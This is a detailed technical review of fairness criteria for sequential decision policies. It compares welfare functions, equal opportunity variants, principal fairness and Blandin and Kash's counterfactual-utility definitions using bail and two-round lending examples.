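Siddique, Li and colleagues add the running total of rewards, $R$, to the state. At each step, they reward the learner with the increase in welfare, $W(R + r) - W(R)$, where $r$ is the new rewards from that step. These increases add up to the final welfare, so the Bellman equation applies again, though with many more states. But maximizing their expected sum maximizes expected welfare, while the paper's stated goal is to maximize the welfare of expected returns.

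### When people compete only for resources

In many allocation problems, one person's circumstances affect another's only through a shared budget. Tu and colleagues model this as a weakly coupled MDP, in which each person has a separate MDP and a resource limit restricts their combined actions at each step. Their experiments use ageing machines, and the operator can replace only a few at a time.

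The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Ten machines with three possible conditions each have 59,049 combined states. If the machines are identical, only the number in each condition matters, which leaves 66 cases.

Tu and colleagues prove that when everyone's MDP is identical, a decision-maker can ignore the Gini weights and maximize the unweighted sum of expected returns, using a policy that treats people interchangeably. Any policy has a version that treats people this way and gives each of them the average expected return. No other division of the same total has a higher Gini score, so the score can then be raised only by increasing the total.

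With five machines, the best possible Gini score was 13.77. A neural network that Tu and colleagues trained on several problem sizes scored 13.28, compared with 12.47 for a standard method called the Whittle index and 8.95 for random choices. The theorem concerns expected returns, so rewards in a single run can still be very uneven. It also doesn't cover people whose circumstances differ, which is where most fairness complaints arise.

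### Experiments and tests from 2025 and 2026

Rewards can be divided more fairly with only a small loss in the total. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) maximizes welfare from a fixed set of past data, with a penalty for straying too far from what the data covers. The method was tested in a maze with three goals, each standing for a different party, using data from 300 runs of a policy that moved at random. Maximizing the sum gave a total return of 0.086 and a score of 0.500 on Jain's index, which is 1 when all shares are equal and $1/n$ when one of $n$ parties gets everything. Maximizing Nash welfare gave almost complete equality, with an index of 0.996, and a total of 0.082, about 5% lower.

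Siddique, Li and colleagues try to make a trained policy fairer without retraining it. A second network estimates how each action would affect welfare, and the method makes the policy more likely to choose the actions with better estimated effects. In a simulation of two endangered species, the method protected the scarcer species better than training for fairness from the start.

The adjustment helped much less in a harvesting task with four crops. The lowest crop return was 0.01 for ordinary PPO, 0.03 after the adjustment and 52.12 for PPO trained on the Gini function. Training on the Gini function reduced the total return from 700 to 483, and it failed to help the lowest crop with two other learning algorithms. The adjustment probably can't help much when a policy has never learned to harvest a crop.

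In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, act in the same environment and each receives its own reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) shows that two methods can earn similar total rewards but share them very differently. In a game where agents clean a river so that apples grow, one method produced 1,405 apples with a Nash welfare of 65, and another produced 1,353 with a Nash welfare of 270.

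Averages can also hide unfair episodes. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) searches for them, counting an episode as a failure if Jain's index of the agents' rewards is at or below a threshold, such as 0.80. The search starts from random runs of a trained policy and favours those that look unfair or in which the agents only narrowly preferred the actions they chose. It then changes the agents' positions and speeds partway through a run and lets the policy continue. In a game where three predators chase one prey, the search found an average of 4,523 failures, compared with 883 for random testing.

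These counts show that the search works, but they don't measure how often the policy is unfair in normal use, because the search is designed to create difficult situations. Jain's index also ignores the size of the rewards. Wang and Xie note that (3, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 4) score the same, so a policy could pass by giving everyone equally small rewards.

### Adding a baseline

Like demographic parity, the welfare functions above depend only on what people get or expect under the policy being judged. If two people each get a return of 4, the score is the same whether 4 was the most either could have had or one of them could have had 40. Blandin and Kash's criticism therefore applies to welfare functions when they are used to test a given policy.

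It applies less to a policy that maximizes one of them. That policy is chosen from all available policies, so if the function is efficient, as Gini is, no other policy can make one person better off without making another worse off. Demographic parity doesn't guarantee this. But the function leaves out the decision-maker's loss unless the designer includes it. In the earlier example, groups A and B both gain from loans on average, so maximizing the Gini score of their benefits means approving everyone, whatever it costs the lender.

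A baseline accounts for what each person would have received otherwise. Nash's original bargaining theory already has one, since it multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose two people would receive (4, 0) if the current policy continued. Moving to (8, 2) gives gains of 4 and 2, with a product of 8, while moving to (4.5, 4.5) gives gains of 0.5 and 4.5, with a product of 2.25. The baseline reverses the earlier ranking by protecting the first person's head start. Weng mentions another option, which is to minimize the distance to an ideal point, usually the best return that each person could have had.

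## Who counts as qualified, and how a policy can change the answer

Equal opportunity requires equally good outcomes only among the qualified members of each group, so every version of it needs a rule for deciding who is qualified. Blandin and Kash first criticized the rules that earlier versions used in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021).

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

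1. Equal opportunity compares qualified people only, and leaves everyone else out.
2. Existing versions decide who is qualified from people's situation at the start, or from what happens to them under the policy that the test is judging.
3. How well a person could do may depend on decisions that this policy never makes.

A policy can therefore pass the test while treating badly some people who would have counted as qualified under different decisions. One sound example is enough to prove that this can happen. How often it happens depends mostly on the third premise, which is true in some settings and false in others. Admitting or refusing a student does not change the grades she already has, but refusing someone a loan may well change their finances.

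The first premise is true of the standard definition, but one recent variant doesn't use a qualified set. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) instead compares people with the same observed features. For example, applicants with the same test score, whether high or low, must have the same chance of admission regardless of gender. A version about outcomes requires that they have the same chance of graduating with honours. The comparison can still mislead if an earlier decision shaped the scores, such as a school's decision to coach only the boys.

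The second premise also has exceptions. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) compares people by what would happen to them under each possible decision. Coston and colleagues (2020) compare people by what would happen without an intervention. Blandin and Kash acknowledge that their use of counterfactuals resembles Imai and Jiang's. They are therefore criticizing the standard classification test and the versions of it that researchers adapted for MDPs.

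### Reoffending after release or detention

In Imai and Jiang's main example, a judge decides whether to release or detain someone whose criminal case is pending. The relevant outcome is whether the person commits a new crime before the case ends. Blandin and Kash use the same example for people who already have a conviction.

The decision can affect the outcome, so each person has two potential outcomes, one if released and one if detained. The four possible combinations are called principal strata, a concept Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002.

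| Stratum | If released | If detained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Backlash | No new crime | New crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
| Dangerous | New crime | New crime |

The judge's decision determines which outcome occurs, but it cannot change a person's stratum. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so records alone aren't enough to tell which stratum a person belongs to. People can commit crimes even in detention. Imai and Jiang considered assuming that they can't, which would remove the backlash and dangerous strata, but they had found such crimes in real data.

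The standard test counts as qualified everyone who in fact commits no new crime. This includes all safe people, the backlash people whom the judge releases and the preventable people whom the judge detains. The test therefore compares this release rate between groups:

$$\frac{\text{safe released} + \text{backlash released}}{\text{all safe} + \text{backlash released} + \text{preventable detained}}.$$

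The judge controls two of the three terms in the denominator. Preventable people especially don't belong there, because they count as qualified for release only if the judge doesn't release them.

Blandin and Kash give an example with 500 people in each group. They took the majority's numbers from Imai and Jiang and changed the minority's.

| Stratum | Minority: released | Minority: detained | Majority: released | Majority: detained |
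|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 160 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| Backlash | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Preventable | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Dangerous | 30 | 120 | 20 | 80 |

In each group, 300 people commit no new crime, and the judge releases 180 of them. That release rate is 60% in both groups, so the policy passes the standard test.

If the qualified are the people who would not reoffend if released, meaning everyone in the safe and backlash strata, then the minority has 260 qualified people and the majority has 240. The judge released 180 in each group, which is 69% of the minority's and 75% of the majority's. The standard test does not detect this difference because the judge detained 40 minority members of the backlash stratum, compared with 20 in the majority. Detention led them to reoffend, so the test excludes them. Blandin and Kash call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

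Part of their explanation is that the judge also releases more preventable people from the minority, but their table shows 10 out of 90 released, against 80 out of 160 in the majority. The groups also differ before the judge decides anything, with 60 backlash people in the minority and 40 in the majority. If the judge had released half the backlash people in both groups, the minority's rate would have been 190 out of 260, or 73%. About a third of the gap between 69% and 75% therefore comes from the make-up of the groups and the rest from harsher treatment.

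Blandin and Kash also make a stronger claim, that the standard test can pass an unfair policy even if the two groups are identical. Another illustration shows that this is correct. In it, both groups have the majority's make-up of 200 safe, 40 backlash, 160 preventable and 100 dangerous people. The judge treats the majority as before. In the minority, the judge releases 112 safe people instead of 160, but all 160 preventable people instead of 80.

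| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Release rate on the standard test | 132 of 220 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Release rate among those who would not reoffend if released | 132 of 240 (55%) | 180 of 240 (75%) |
| Release rate for the whole group | 312 of 500 (62%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |
| People who commit a new crime | 280 | 200 |

The judge detains 48 more harmless people in the minority, yet the overall release rates make it look as if the minority was treated more leniently. Demographic parity lets a decision-maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which led Hardt and colleagues to propose equal opportunity. But equal opportunity has much the same flaw when decisions affect outcomes, as in this example.

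A judge who wants to prevent crime would have no reason to exploit this loophole, because the judge can remove people from the qualified set only by choosing a decision after which they reoffend over one that would have prevented the crime. Such decisions are more likely to come from prejudice or poor information about one group, and the resulting policy can pass the test even if nobody meant to cheat.

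One-off lending decisions avoid this problem. An applicant can repay a loan only after receiving it, so "would repay" already means "would repay if the lender granted the loan". A refusal may prevent the lender from learning whether the applicant would repay, but it doesn't change whether they would. The problem arises only when the outcome can occur after either decision, as a new crime can, or when one decision in a series affects the next.

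### Which people to compare instead

Imai and Jiang's own requirement, principal fairness, is that the decision be independent of group membership within each stratum. For a decision $D$, a stratum $R$ and a group $Z$,

$$P(D \mid R, Z) = P(D \mid R).$$

For each type of person, such as safe or backlash, the judge must release the same share in both groups. In Blandin and Kash's table, the judge releases a third of the minority's backlash people and half of the majority's, so the policy fails this requirement.

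Blandin and Kash consider principal fairness too strict because it requires equal release rates even for dangerous people, whom they think the judge has no good reason to release. They prefer to combine the safe and backlash strata into one qualified set.

Combining strata can change whether decisions count as fair, as in the table Imai and Jiang originally published. In both groups, the judge releases 80% of safe people, half of backlash and preventable people, and 20% of dangerous people, which satisfies principal fairness. But one group has 150 safe and 60 backlash people, and the other has 200 and 40. These two strata together make up the people who would not reoffend if released, and the judge releases 150 of 210 (71%) in the first group and 180 of 240 (75%) in the second. Blandin and Kash write that this original example also satisfies their test, but by these numbers it does not.

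Imai and Jiang point out that the judge's decisions in the same table don't meet Coston and colleagues' requirement. Among people who would reoffend if released, the judge detains 66% of one group and 62% of the other, because the first group has a larger share of dangerous people.

Whether such gaps are unfair depends on whether a judge may treat the strata differently. Neither a safe person nor a backlash person commits a new crime if released, but detaining the backlash person causes one, so if anything the judge has more reason to release that person. In the original table, the judge releases backlash people less often than safe people in both groups, and the group with more backlash people suffers more from it. Principal fairness allows this pattern, which a test that combines the two strata would reject.

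Imai and Jiang consider three standard tests together, which require the groups to have equal detention rates overall, equal reoffending rates among people who receive the same decision, and equal detention rates among people with the same outcome. They prove that passing all three is equivalent to principal fairness if both groups have the same mix of strata and detention never causes a crime. An auditor could then check for principal fairness without knowing anyone's stratum. But Imai and Jiang expect the mix to differ between groups in many real cases, because past discrimination affects people's circumstances.

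### When only one group gets the chance to qualify

In an MDP, a policy can affect people's qualifications before it reaches the decision that a test examines. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* includes a version of equal opportunity that applies at every step $h$:

$$P(a_h = 1 \mid y_h = 1, \text{majority}) = P(a_h = 1 \mid y_h = 1, \text{minority}).$$

Here $a_h = 1$ means approval, and $y_h = 1$ means the person is qualified at that step. The lender may use a different policy for each group.

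Suppose that people with a high credit score are qualified, and that 10% of the majority and 10% of the minority start with one. The lender approves every high scorer. It also approves the majority's low scorers, 60% of whom build up a high score by the next step, but it refuses the minority's low scorers, and none of them improve.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers at step 1 | 10% | 10% |
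| Approval rate for high scorers at step 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Approval rate for low scorers at step 1 | 100% | 0% |
| High scorers at step 2 | 64% | 10% |
| Approval rate for high scorers at step 2 | 100% | 100% |

The majority's 64% is the original 10% plus 60% of the other 90%. The policy passes the test at both steps, although it has given only one group the chance to become qualified. (The zeros and 100% rates here stand for values very close to them, because the paper's theorems rule out exact ones.)

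The test compares approval rates among the qualified, and these don't depend on how many qualified people there are. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) likewise notes that a classifier's error rates conditional on the true label stay the same when a group's share of positive cases changes, while overall acceptance rates can shift. Demographic parity compares overall approval rates, so it would detect the problem at the first step, when the lender approves 100% of the majority and 10% of the minority.

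Combining the steps into one test would not help. The stepwise paper suggests, as an extension, averaging the approval rates for qualified people over all steps, giving more weight to steps where more of a group's members are qualified. In this example, every rate is 100%, so both groups' averages are also 100%.

The judge could exploit the flaw only by causing crimes, but the lender may have a financial reason to choose such a policy. Suppose a loan to a low scorer loses the lender 1 now, and each low scorer who rises brings in 2 at the next step. If a low scorer has a 60% chance of rising, the loan is worth 0.2 on average. If the minority's low scorers have the same chance, refusing them costs the lender money. But the stepwise paper allows the groups to have different dynamics. If only 40% of the minority's low scorers would rise, a loan to one of them is worth −0.2 on average, and the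 policy in the table is the most profitable, even though lending to them would have raised the minority's share of high scorers from 10% to 46%.

One defence is that a lender owes equal treatment to people who are qualified now, and has no duty to make unprofitable loans so that others can qualify later. The stepwise paper takes a related view, attributing the problem of groups' long-term well-being to a mismatch between the institution's rewards and what is good for people, and holding that stepwise constraints are still a way to build a fair MDP. This defence of a limited requirement is reasonable, at least when the loans would lose money. It is much weaker when the minority's chance of rising is also 60%, because the lender then refuses loans that would have benefited both sides, and its policy still meets the requirement.

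A more direct solution is to measure qualifications themselves, as Yin and colleagues' method can. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) measures how much each group's qualifications improve and adjusts for groups that start at different levels. In the illustration, both groups start at the same level, but the share of high scorers rises by 54 percentage points in the majority and does not rise in the minority.

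A policy can help people by changing who is qualified, so forbidding it to do so would be a mistake. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, study performativity, where predictions influence what they predict. They use this influence to steer a population towards long-term fairness, and show that it can resolve conflicts between definitions of group fairness. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) explains that the well-known conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions disappears once the groups have equal shares of positive cases. But it notes that this kind of reform implicitly relies on treating groups differently, which has moral drawbacks of its own.

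### Qualified at the first application

Wen and colleagues avoid the problem of a changing qualified set by fixing the set in advance. Each starting state has a label, qualified or unqualified, and their version of equal opportunity requires

$$\mathbb{E}[W_\pi \mid \text{qualified at the start, majority}] = \mathbb{E}[W_\pi \mid \text{qualified at the start, minority}],$$

where $W_\pi$ is, as before, a person's benefit under policy $\pi$. In their loan example, applicants are qualified if their probability of repaying is at or above some threshold. Wen and colleagues say openly that the policy can "act arbitrarily" towards everyone else.

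A lender can't manipulate this set, because it is complete before the first decision. But Blandin and Kash object that the set can become out of date. They demonstrate this with the two-round loan example from the first section. Prime applicants repay with probability 70% in the first round and 80% in the second, and subprime applicants with probability 60% in the first and 70% in the second. One third of minority applicants and two thirds of majority applicants are prime.

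A loan that the applicant repays with probability $p$ is worth $3p$ to the lender on average, and a rejection is worth 2, so in a single round the loan is better when $p$ is above 2/3. Blandin and Kash use 2/3 as the threshold for qualification, which Wen and colleagues had left unspecified. At the first application, prime applicants are above the threshold and subprime applicants are below it.

A policy could grant both loans to every prime applicant and reject every subprime applicant twice. A prime applicant in either group can then expect a total benefit of 2.5, so the policy passes Wen and colleagues' test.

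Yet in the second round, subprime applicants are as likely to repay as prime applicants were in the first. A loan would now bring the lender 2.1 instead of 2 and the applicant 1.1 instead of 0. Blandin and Kash find it unfair to treat these applicants as "forever unqualified" because of where they started, and the policy fails their test.

Unlike in the two earlier examples, the lender's decisions here don't affect anyone's probability of repaying. For subprime applicants, that probability rises from 60% to 70% whether or not they get the first loan, so there is no self-fulfilling prophecy. The example shows only that a definition can rely on qualifications measured too early.

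Applying the same threshold again in the second round corrects this without a comparison to other policies. Every applicant is above the threshold by then, and the prime-only policy fails because it approves one third of the qualified minority applicants and two thirds of the qualified majority applicants. Checking qualifications at each step works here, although it didn't in the credit-score illustration.

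| Test | Lending only to prime applicants | Giving only majority low scorers a chance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, qualified at the start | Passes | Passes |
| Equal opportunity, qualified at each step | Fails | Passes |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails |

Demographic parity exposes both problems because it counts everyone, but it also rules out policies that are easier to defend. In the two-round example, the lender's most profitable policy rejects subprime applicants once and otherwise lends to everyone. Average benefits are 1.57 for the minority and 2.03 for the majority, so this policy fails demographic parity too, even though the groups differ only in their shares of prime and subprime applicants.

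If the threshold were 60% or lower, everyone would be qualified from the start, and Wen and colleagues' version of equal opportunity would be the same as demographic parity, which the prime-only policy fails. The example is therefore a criticism of their definition with a particular threshold, though a natural one for a lender to choose.

No well-informed lender would want to lend only to prime applicants, because doing so earns 4.0 from each subprime applicant over the two rounds, compared with 4.1 under the most profitable policy. The most profitable policy also passes Wen and colleagues' test, since it treats prime applicants in both groups alike. Their method looks for the most profitable policy that passes, so it would not select the prime-only policy. The example is therefore a much stronger objection to using the test alone to audit a lender's existing policy than to using it as a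 constraint on profit.

Wen and colleagues' own loan model gives a more worrying case, because in it a rejection can reduce an applicant's chance of repaying later loans. Suppose the threshold is 2/3, the bank judges applicants by its estimate $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a rejection does as much damage as a default ($\tau = 1$). The two applicants below both start at 60%, so neither is qualified.

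| Record at the start | Estimate at the start | After two rejections | After two repaid loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 60% | 50% | 67% |
| (3, 2) | 60% | 43% | 71% |

Two repaid loans would raise either applicant to or above the threshold, while two rejections would leave both further below it. Because neither was qualified at the start, the test does not limit how the bank treats them. The bank could lend to the majority applicants with these records and reject the minority applicants, whose original label of "unqualified" would then look accurate.

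Minority applicants start with shorter records in this model, so a bank that rejects everyone whose estimate is 60% would harm them more than it harms others, even if it ignores race.

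## Defining the qualified by what another policy would have achieved

Blandin and Kash count a person as qualified if some available policy would have given a good outcome to both that person and the decision-maker. Under this definition, a bank can't make applicants unqualified by rejecting them, because the definition also considers policies the bank didn't follow.

### Benefit, cost and two thresholds

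Let $M$ be the set of available policies. $W_m$ is the benefit that a person can expect under policy $m$, and $C_m$ is the cost that the decision-maker can expect from that person. The threshold $\tau$ is the smallest benefit that counts as a good outcome for the person, and $\rho$ is the largest cost that counts as a good outcome for the decision-maker. A person is qualified, written $\Gamma = 1$, if

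$$\exists\, m' \in M:\quad W_{m'} \ge \tau \;\text{ and }\; C_{m'} \le \rho.$$

The same policy has to meet both conditions, but different people can qualify through different policies. Policy $m$ satisfies Utility Equal Opportunity if

$$P(W_m \ge \tau \mid Z=0,\, \Gamma=1) = P(W_m \ge \tau \mid Z=1,\, \Gamma=1).$$

This is the threshold form, which compares the shares of qualified people in each group who get a good outcome. The expectation form compares their average benefits:

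$$\mathbb{E}[W_m \mid Z=0,\, \Gamma=1] = \mathbb{E}[W_m \mid Z=1,\, \Gamma=1].$$

Removing the condition $\Gamma = 1$ from either formula gives Utility Demographic Parity. Its expectation form is the same as Wen and colleagues' demographic parity. These names come from the 2023 journal version. The 2021 preprint, *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, called the two requirements Counterfactual Utility Equal Opportunity and Welfare Demographic Parity.

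The older classifier test is a special case. If acceptance gives a benefit of 1, a wrong prediction has a cost of 1, $\tau = 1$ and $\rho = 0$, then the qualified are exactly the people with $Y = 1$. In the judge example, release is the benefit and a new crime is the cost, so the qualified are the people who would not reoffend if released.

### Verdicts on the two-round loan

For the two-round loan, Blandin and Kash set $\tau = 1$ and $\rho = -4$. An applicant who repays one loan and defaults on the other gets a benefit of exactly 1, and a lender who rejects the same applicant twice earns 4. The lender's most profitable policy, which rejects subprime applicants only in the first round, meets both thresholds for everyone, so all applicants are qualified. Under this policy, prime applicants can expect a benefit of 2.5 while the lender earns 4.5 from them, and for subprime applicants the figures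 are 1.1 and 4.1.

The prime-only policy gives subprime applicants a benefit of 0. As a result, 0.34 of minority applicants and 0.66 of majority applicants reach the threshold (Blandin and Kash round one third and two thirds to these figures), so the policy fails.

The most profitable policy satisfies the threshold form because every applicant in both groups reaches the threshold, so this form costs a well-informed lender nothing in this example. The same policy fails the expectation form because the average benefit is lower in the minority. If the groups are the same size, one of the cheapest ways for the lender to equalize these averages is to refuse the first loan to 7 in every 11 prime majority applicants, which would not benefit the minority.

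Blandin and Kash prefer thresholds partly because a few extreme values can dominate an average. In an example from the preprint, neither an average nor a single threshold is enough. A company could equalize average pay by giving huge salaries to a few senior minority employees and underpaying the rest, while a single threshold would ensure only that equal shares of each group earn above that level. Equal pay at every level would require equalizing the whole distribution of benefits, which the preprint notes may be impossible for some benefit functions.

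Everyone qualifies for the two-round loan, so a policy satisfies Utility Demographic Parity exactly when it satisfies Utility Equal Opportunity. The example shows the problem with a label fixed at the first application, but some applicants must be unqualified to show what the counterfactual condition adds to a comparison of everyone. Suppose subprime applicants repaid a second loan with probability 65% instead of 70%. A loan in either round would then earn the lender less than a rejection, so no policy that ever lent to them could earn the required 4. They would be unqualified, and the prime-only policy would satisfy Utility Equal Opportunity but still fail Utility Demographic Parity.

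The probability threshold is two thirds, so subprime applicants are qualified at 67% but not at 66%, although the lender's expected earnings from the second loan differ by only 0.03. Such a sharp boundary is awkward when the lender has to estimate the probability, because a small error near the threshold can change whether applicants are judged qualified.

The test also has two of the weaknesses of demographic parity. A lender who rejects everyone passes because 0% of each group reaches the threshold, even though all of these applicants could have had a good outcome at no loss to the lender. A lender who serves only prime applicants from the minority and only subprime applicants from the majority also passes, because one third of each group gets a good outcome.

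### Expected outcomes and actual outcomes

In the MDP version, $W$ and $C$ are expected values given the applicant's starting state. A subprime applicant under the most profitable policy therefore counts as well served, with an expected benefit of 1.1, even though 30% of these applicants default on their only loan. Blandin and Kash, however, describe a good outcome as having at least one loan granted and repaid, which seems to refer to actual outcomes rather than expected values.

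Taking that description literally changes the result. Suppose that whether each applicant would repay each loan is already settled but unknown, and that the two repayments are independent. An applicant is qualified if they would repay at least one of the loans. The most profitable policy gives every qualified prime applicant a loan they repay, but it misses subprime applicants who would have repaid only the first loan. Among the qualified, 87% of the minority and 93% of the majority get a good outcome, so the policy fails.

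Both readings have a basis in the paper. For classifiers and the judge, Blandin and Kash include hidden facts, such as whether someone would reoffend, in the description of the person. For the loan, they use only the state. Using only the state is fairer to a lender who can't know who will repay, but it makes the verdict depend on how much detail the state contains.

### Who sets the thresholds

A decision-maker who chooses $\tau$ and $\rho$ can influence the verdict. In the table, $\rho$ stays at $-4$ and only $\tau$ changes.

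| Benefit threshold $\tau$ | Who is qualified | Most profitable policy | Prime-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or lower | Everyone | Passes | Passes |
| Above 0, up to 1.1 | Everyone | Passes | Fails |
| Above 1.1, up to 1.5 | Everyone | Fails | Fails |
| Above 1.5, up to 2.5 | Prime applicants | Passes | Passes |

Raising the standard for good outcomes first makes the test harder to pass, then easier. Once the standard exceeds 1.5, no policy can give subprime applicants the required benefit without costing the lender too much, so the test excludes them from the comparison. The lender could also exclude them by raising its own standard. If it required earnings of 4.2 from each applicant, 0.2 more than it gets by rejecting them, subprime applicants would be unqualified and the prime-only policy would pass.

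Blandin and Kash reply that disagreement about benefits and thresholds is useful, because it separates the question of how decisions affect people from the question of what is fair. They illustrate this with two proposed maps of Chicago's 50 wards. They first measure each resident's benefit by how evenly mixed the ward is, but decide that a mixed ward isn't obviously good for anyone. They then use the share of the ward's potential voters who belong to the resident's own racial group, with a threshold of one half. By that measure, one map looks fairer than the other. But a group with low turnout can be a majority of potential voters and still lose, so they also adjust for turnout, which was 53.7% among Hispanic voters and 70.9% among white voters. Under the adjusted measure, Hispanic residents are much less likely than Black or white residents to live in a ward where their group would probably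 win.

This is a good defence of stating the choices openly. It doesn't show that people will choose well, and one of Blandin and Kash's experiments has a questionable threshold. They tested six classifiers on 1,000 German loan applications, comparing men and women. Wrongly rejecting a good applicant cost 1, lending to a bad one cost 5, and they assumed that applicants bore the same costs as the lender. The lender seemed to face a trade-off between low cost and fairness under the usual classifier measures, but the trade-off disappeared under Utility Demographic Parity with $\tau = -1$.

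With that threshold, however, the only bad outcome is a default. Someone who is wrongly refused has a benefit of −1 and counts as well served, so a bank that refused everyone would get a perfect fairness score. The experiment shows that measuring consequences can change the ranking of algorithms, but this measure doesn't capture unfair refusals.

A threshold would be harder to manipulate if an outside body set it before anyone saw the results. A regulator could also publish the verdict for a range of thresholds, as in the table above, and treat a policy as clearly unfair only if it fails under most reasonable thresholds.

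### Which policies are available

"Some available policy" means any policy in $M$. The choice of $M$ can determine the result for a sequence of decisions, but it hardly matters for a single decision, since a policy of releasing or accepting everyone is enough to show which individuals would have done well.

Suppose the lender's software can't distinguish a first application from a second. The lender must then treat a subprime applicant the same way in both rounds. Two loans would earn the lender 3.9, which is below 4, and two rejections would bring the applicant nothing. Subprime applicants are therefore unqualified under this smaller set of policies, so the prime-only policy passes and the lender avoids the criticism by using less capable software.

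Who counts as qualified also depends on whether $M$ includes randomized policies. In the table's third row, a subprime applicant can reach a benefit of up to 1.5 only if the lender randomizes whether to grant the first loan. If $M$ contains only deterministic policies, these applicants are unqualified at thresholds above 1.1, and both policies pass.

The preprint *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* discusses a related case. If no policy in $M$ affects anyone's benefit, no fair policy exists unless the groups are already equal. Blandin and Kash consider this a virtue, because it prompts the decision-maker to look for interventions outside $M$ or at least to measure how unfair each option is. That is reasonable for Utility Demographic Parity, but with Utility Equal Opportunity a weak set of policies can have the opposite effect, because the people it cannot help may no longer count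 as qualified. The set should therefore include what the institution could reasonably do, not only what its current system does.

### One budget for everyone who qualifies

The definition applies to each person separately, so there may be no policy that serves everyone who qualifies. For example, a lender might have 60 loans to give and 120 qualified applicants, 80 in group A and 40 in group B, each of whom would get an expected benefit of 1.4 from a loan. Each applicant qualifies because the lender could have given that person a loan, even though it can serve only half of them.

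The test can still be satisfied. With $\tau = 1$, the lender can give 40 loans to group A and 20 to group B, choosing the recipients by some feature such as their credit score. Half the qualified people in each group then get a good outcome. But if the lender chooses them by lottery, everyone has an expected benefit of 0.7, which is below the threshold. No one then counts as having a good outcome, so the policy passes the test with a rate of 0% in each group.

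A biased lottery satisfies the threshold form in the same way. If the lender draws 48 people from group A and 12 from group B, a qualified applicant has a 60% chance of a loan in A and a 30% chance in B. The expected benefits are 0.84 and 0.42. Both are below 1, so the threshold form doesn't register the difference, but the expectation form does. The expectation form is therefore better for scarce resources that people receive by chance, even though it tends to reward levelling down.

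Blandin and Kash's framework can include a budget by restricting $M$ to policies the decision-maker can afford. It also allows a person's benefit to depend on decisions about others, as with ward maps. But their two-round loan example treats each applicant separately, and $\rho$ limits the cost of one person but not the cost of having nothing left for the next.

### Computing the qualified set first

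Blandin and Kash's definition uses the same states, actions and policies as the earlier work they criticize, so the fault they find need not come from the MDP itself. Wen and colleagues note that their method works for any subset of starting states, not only those where an applicant is already likely to repay. A lender could therefore work out who is qualified in Blandin and Kash's sense and then give that set to Wen and colleagues' linear program.

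The first stage solves one small linear program for each starting state $s_0$. It looks for the largest benefit that a person starting there could get at an acceptable cost:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,w(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,R(s,a) \ge -\rho,$$

together with the usual flow constraints, with every applicant starting in $s_0$. The starting state is qualified if the maximum is at least $\tau$. For subprime applicants in the two-round loan, the maximum is 1.5, which the lender reaches by always granting the second loan and granting the first half the time.

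The second stage finds the lender's best policy for the whole population. If $q_z$ is the share of applicants who start out qualified in group $z$, the fairness constraint is

$$\frac{1}{q_{\text{maj}}}\sum_{s \in \text{maj, qual}}\sum_a \lambda(s,a)\,w(s,a) = \frac{1}{q_{\text{min}}}\sum_{s \in \text{min, qual}}\sum_a \lambda(s,a)\,w(s,a).$$

This is the expectation form of Utility Equal Opportunity. It is linear because the first stage fixes the qualified set, which the second-stage policy can't change. As with group membership, each state must carry a permanent label recording whether the person started out qualified. The policy may treat two people with identical current records differently because their labels differ.

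The threshold form doesn't fit into this program. Any linear constraint that two occupancy measures satisfy also holds for their average, but averaging two policies that pass the threshold test can produce one that fails. Rejecting everyone passes the test, and so does the lender's most profitable policy. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between these policies, the expected benefits are 1.25 for prime applicants and 0.55 for subprime applicants. Only the prime applicants reach the threshold of 1, so one third of the minority and two thirds of the majority get a good outcome.

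One solution is to choose which starting states should reach the threshold, solve a linear program for that choice, and repeat for every other choice. The two-round loan has four starting states and 16 choices, only four of which give both groups equal shares. With 30 starting states there would be about a billion choices. Integer programming could avoid checking each one, but would lose the guarantee of a solution in polynomial time.

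The criticism of Wen and colleagues' equal opportunity is therefore about the label they chose. That label is easy to replace if only average benefits matter and the lender knows how people would respond to every action, including those it has never tried.

### The 2022 lending experiment

A year before the journal version appeared, Blandin and Kash, in *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards* (2022), tested the kind of weighted reward that they also use in their 2024 paper:

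$$R = \lambda_C R_C + \lambda_Q R_Q + \lambda_F R_F.$$

$R_C$ is the lender's profit, $R_Q$ is the applicant's credit score after the decision, and $R_F$ is higher when the two groups' scores are closer together. The weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each. Maximizing this reward requires no fairness constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do it.

In the simulation, credit scores are 0, 1 or 2. In each of ten rounds, an applicant from one of two groups requests a loan, and the lender can lend only if it has enough cash. Repaying a loan is less likely to raise an applicant's score in the disadvantaged group than in the other group. Blandin and Kash calculated the best policy for three sets of weights. They also used Wen and colleagues' approach to calculate the most profitable policy under an equal opportunity constraint. The constraint limited the gap between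 the groups' approval rates to 5 percentage points among applicants more likely to repay than default. The table gives averages over 5,000 episodes.

| Policy | Total profit | Score, disadvantaged group | Score, advantaged group | Score gap | Gap in share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.937 | 0.648 | 0.745 | 0.097 | 7.7% |
| Profit with equal opportunity constraint | 0.860 | 0.531 | 0.713 | 0.182 | 12.1% |
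| Profit and scores | 0.625 | 0.883 | 0.782 | 0.101 | 5.1% |
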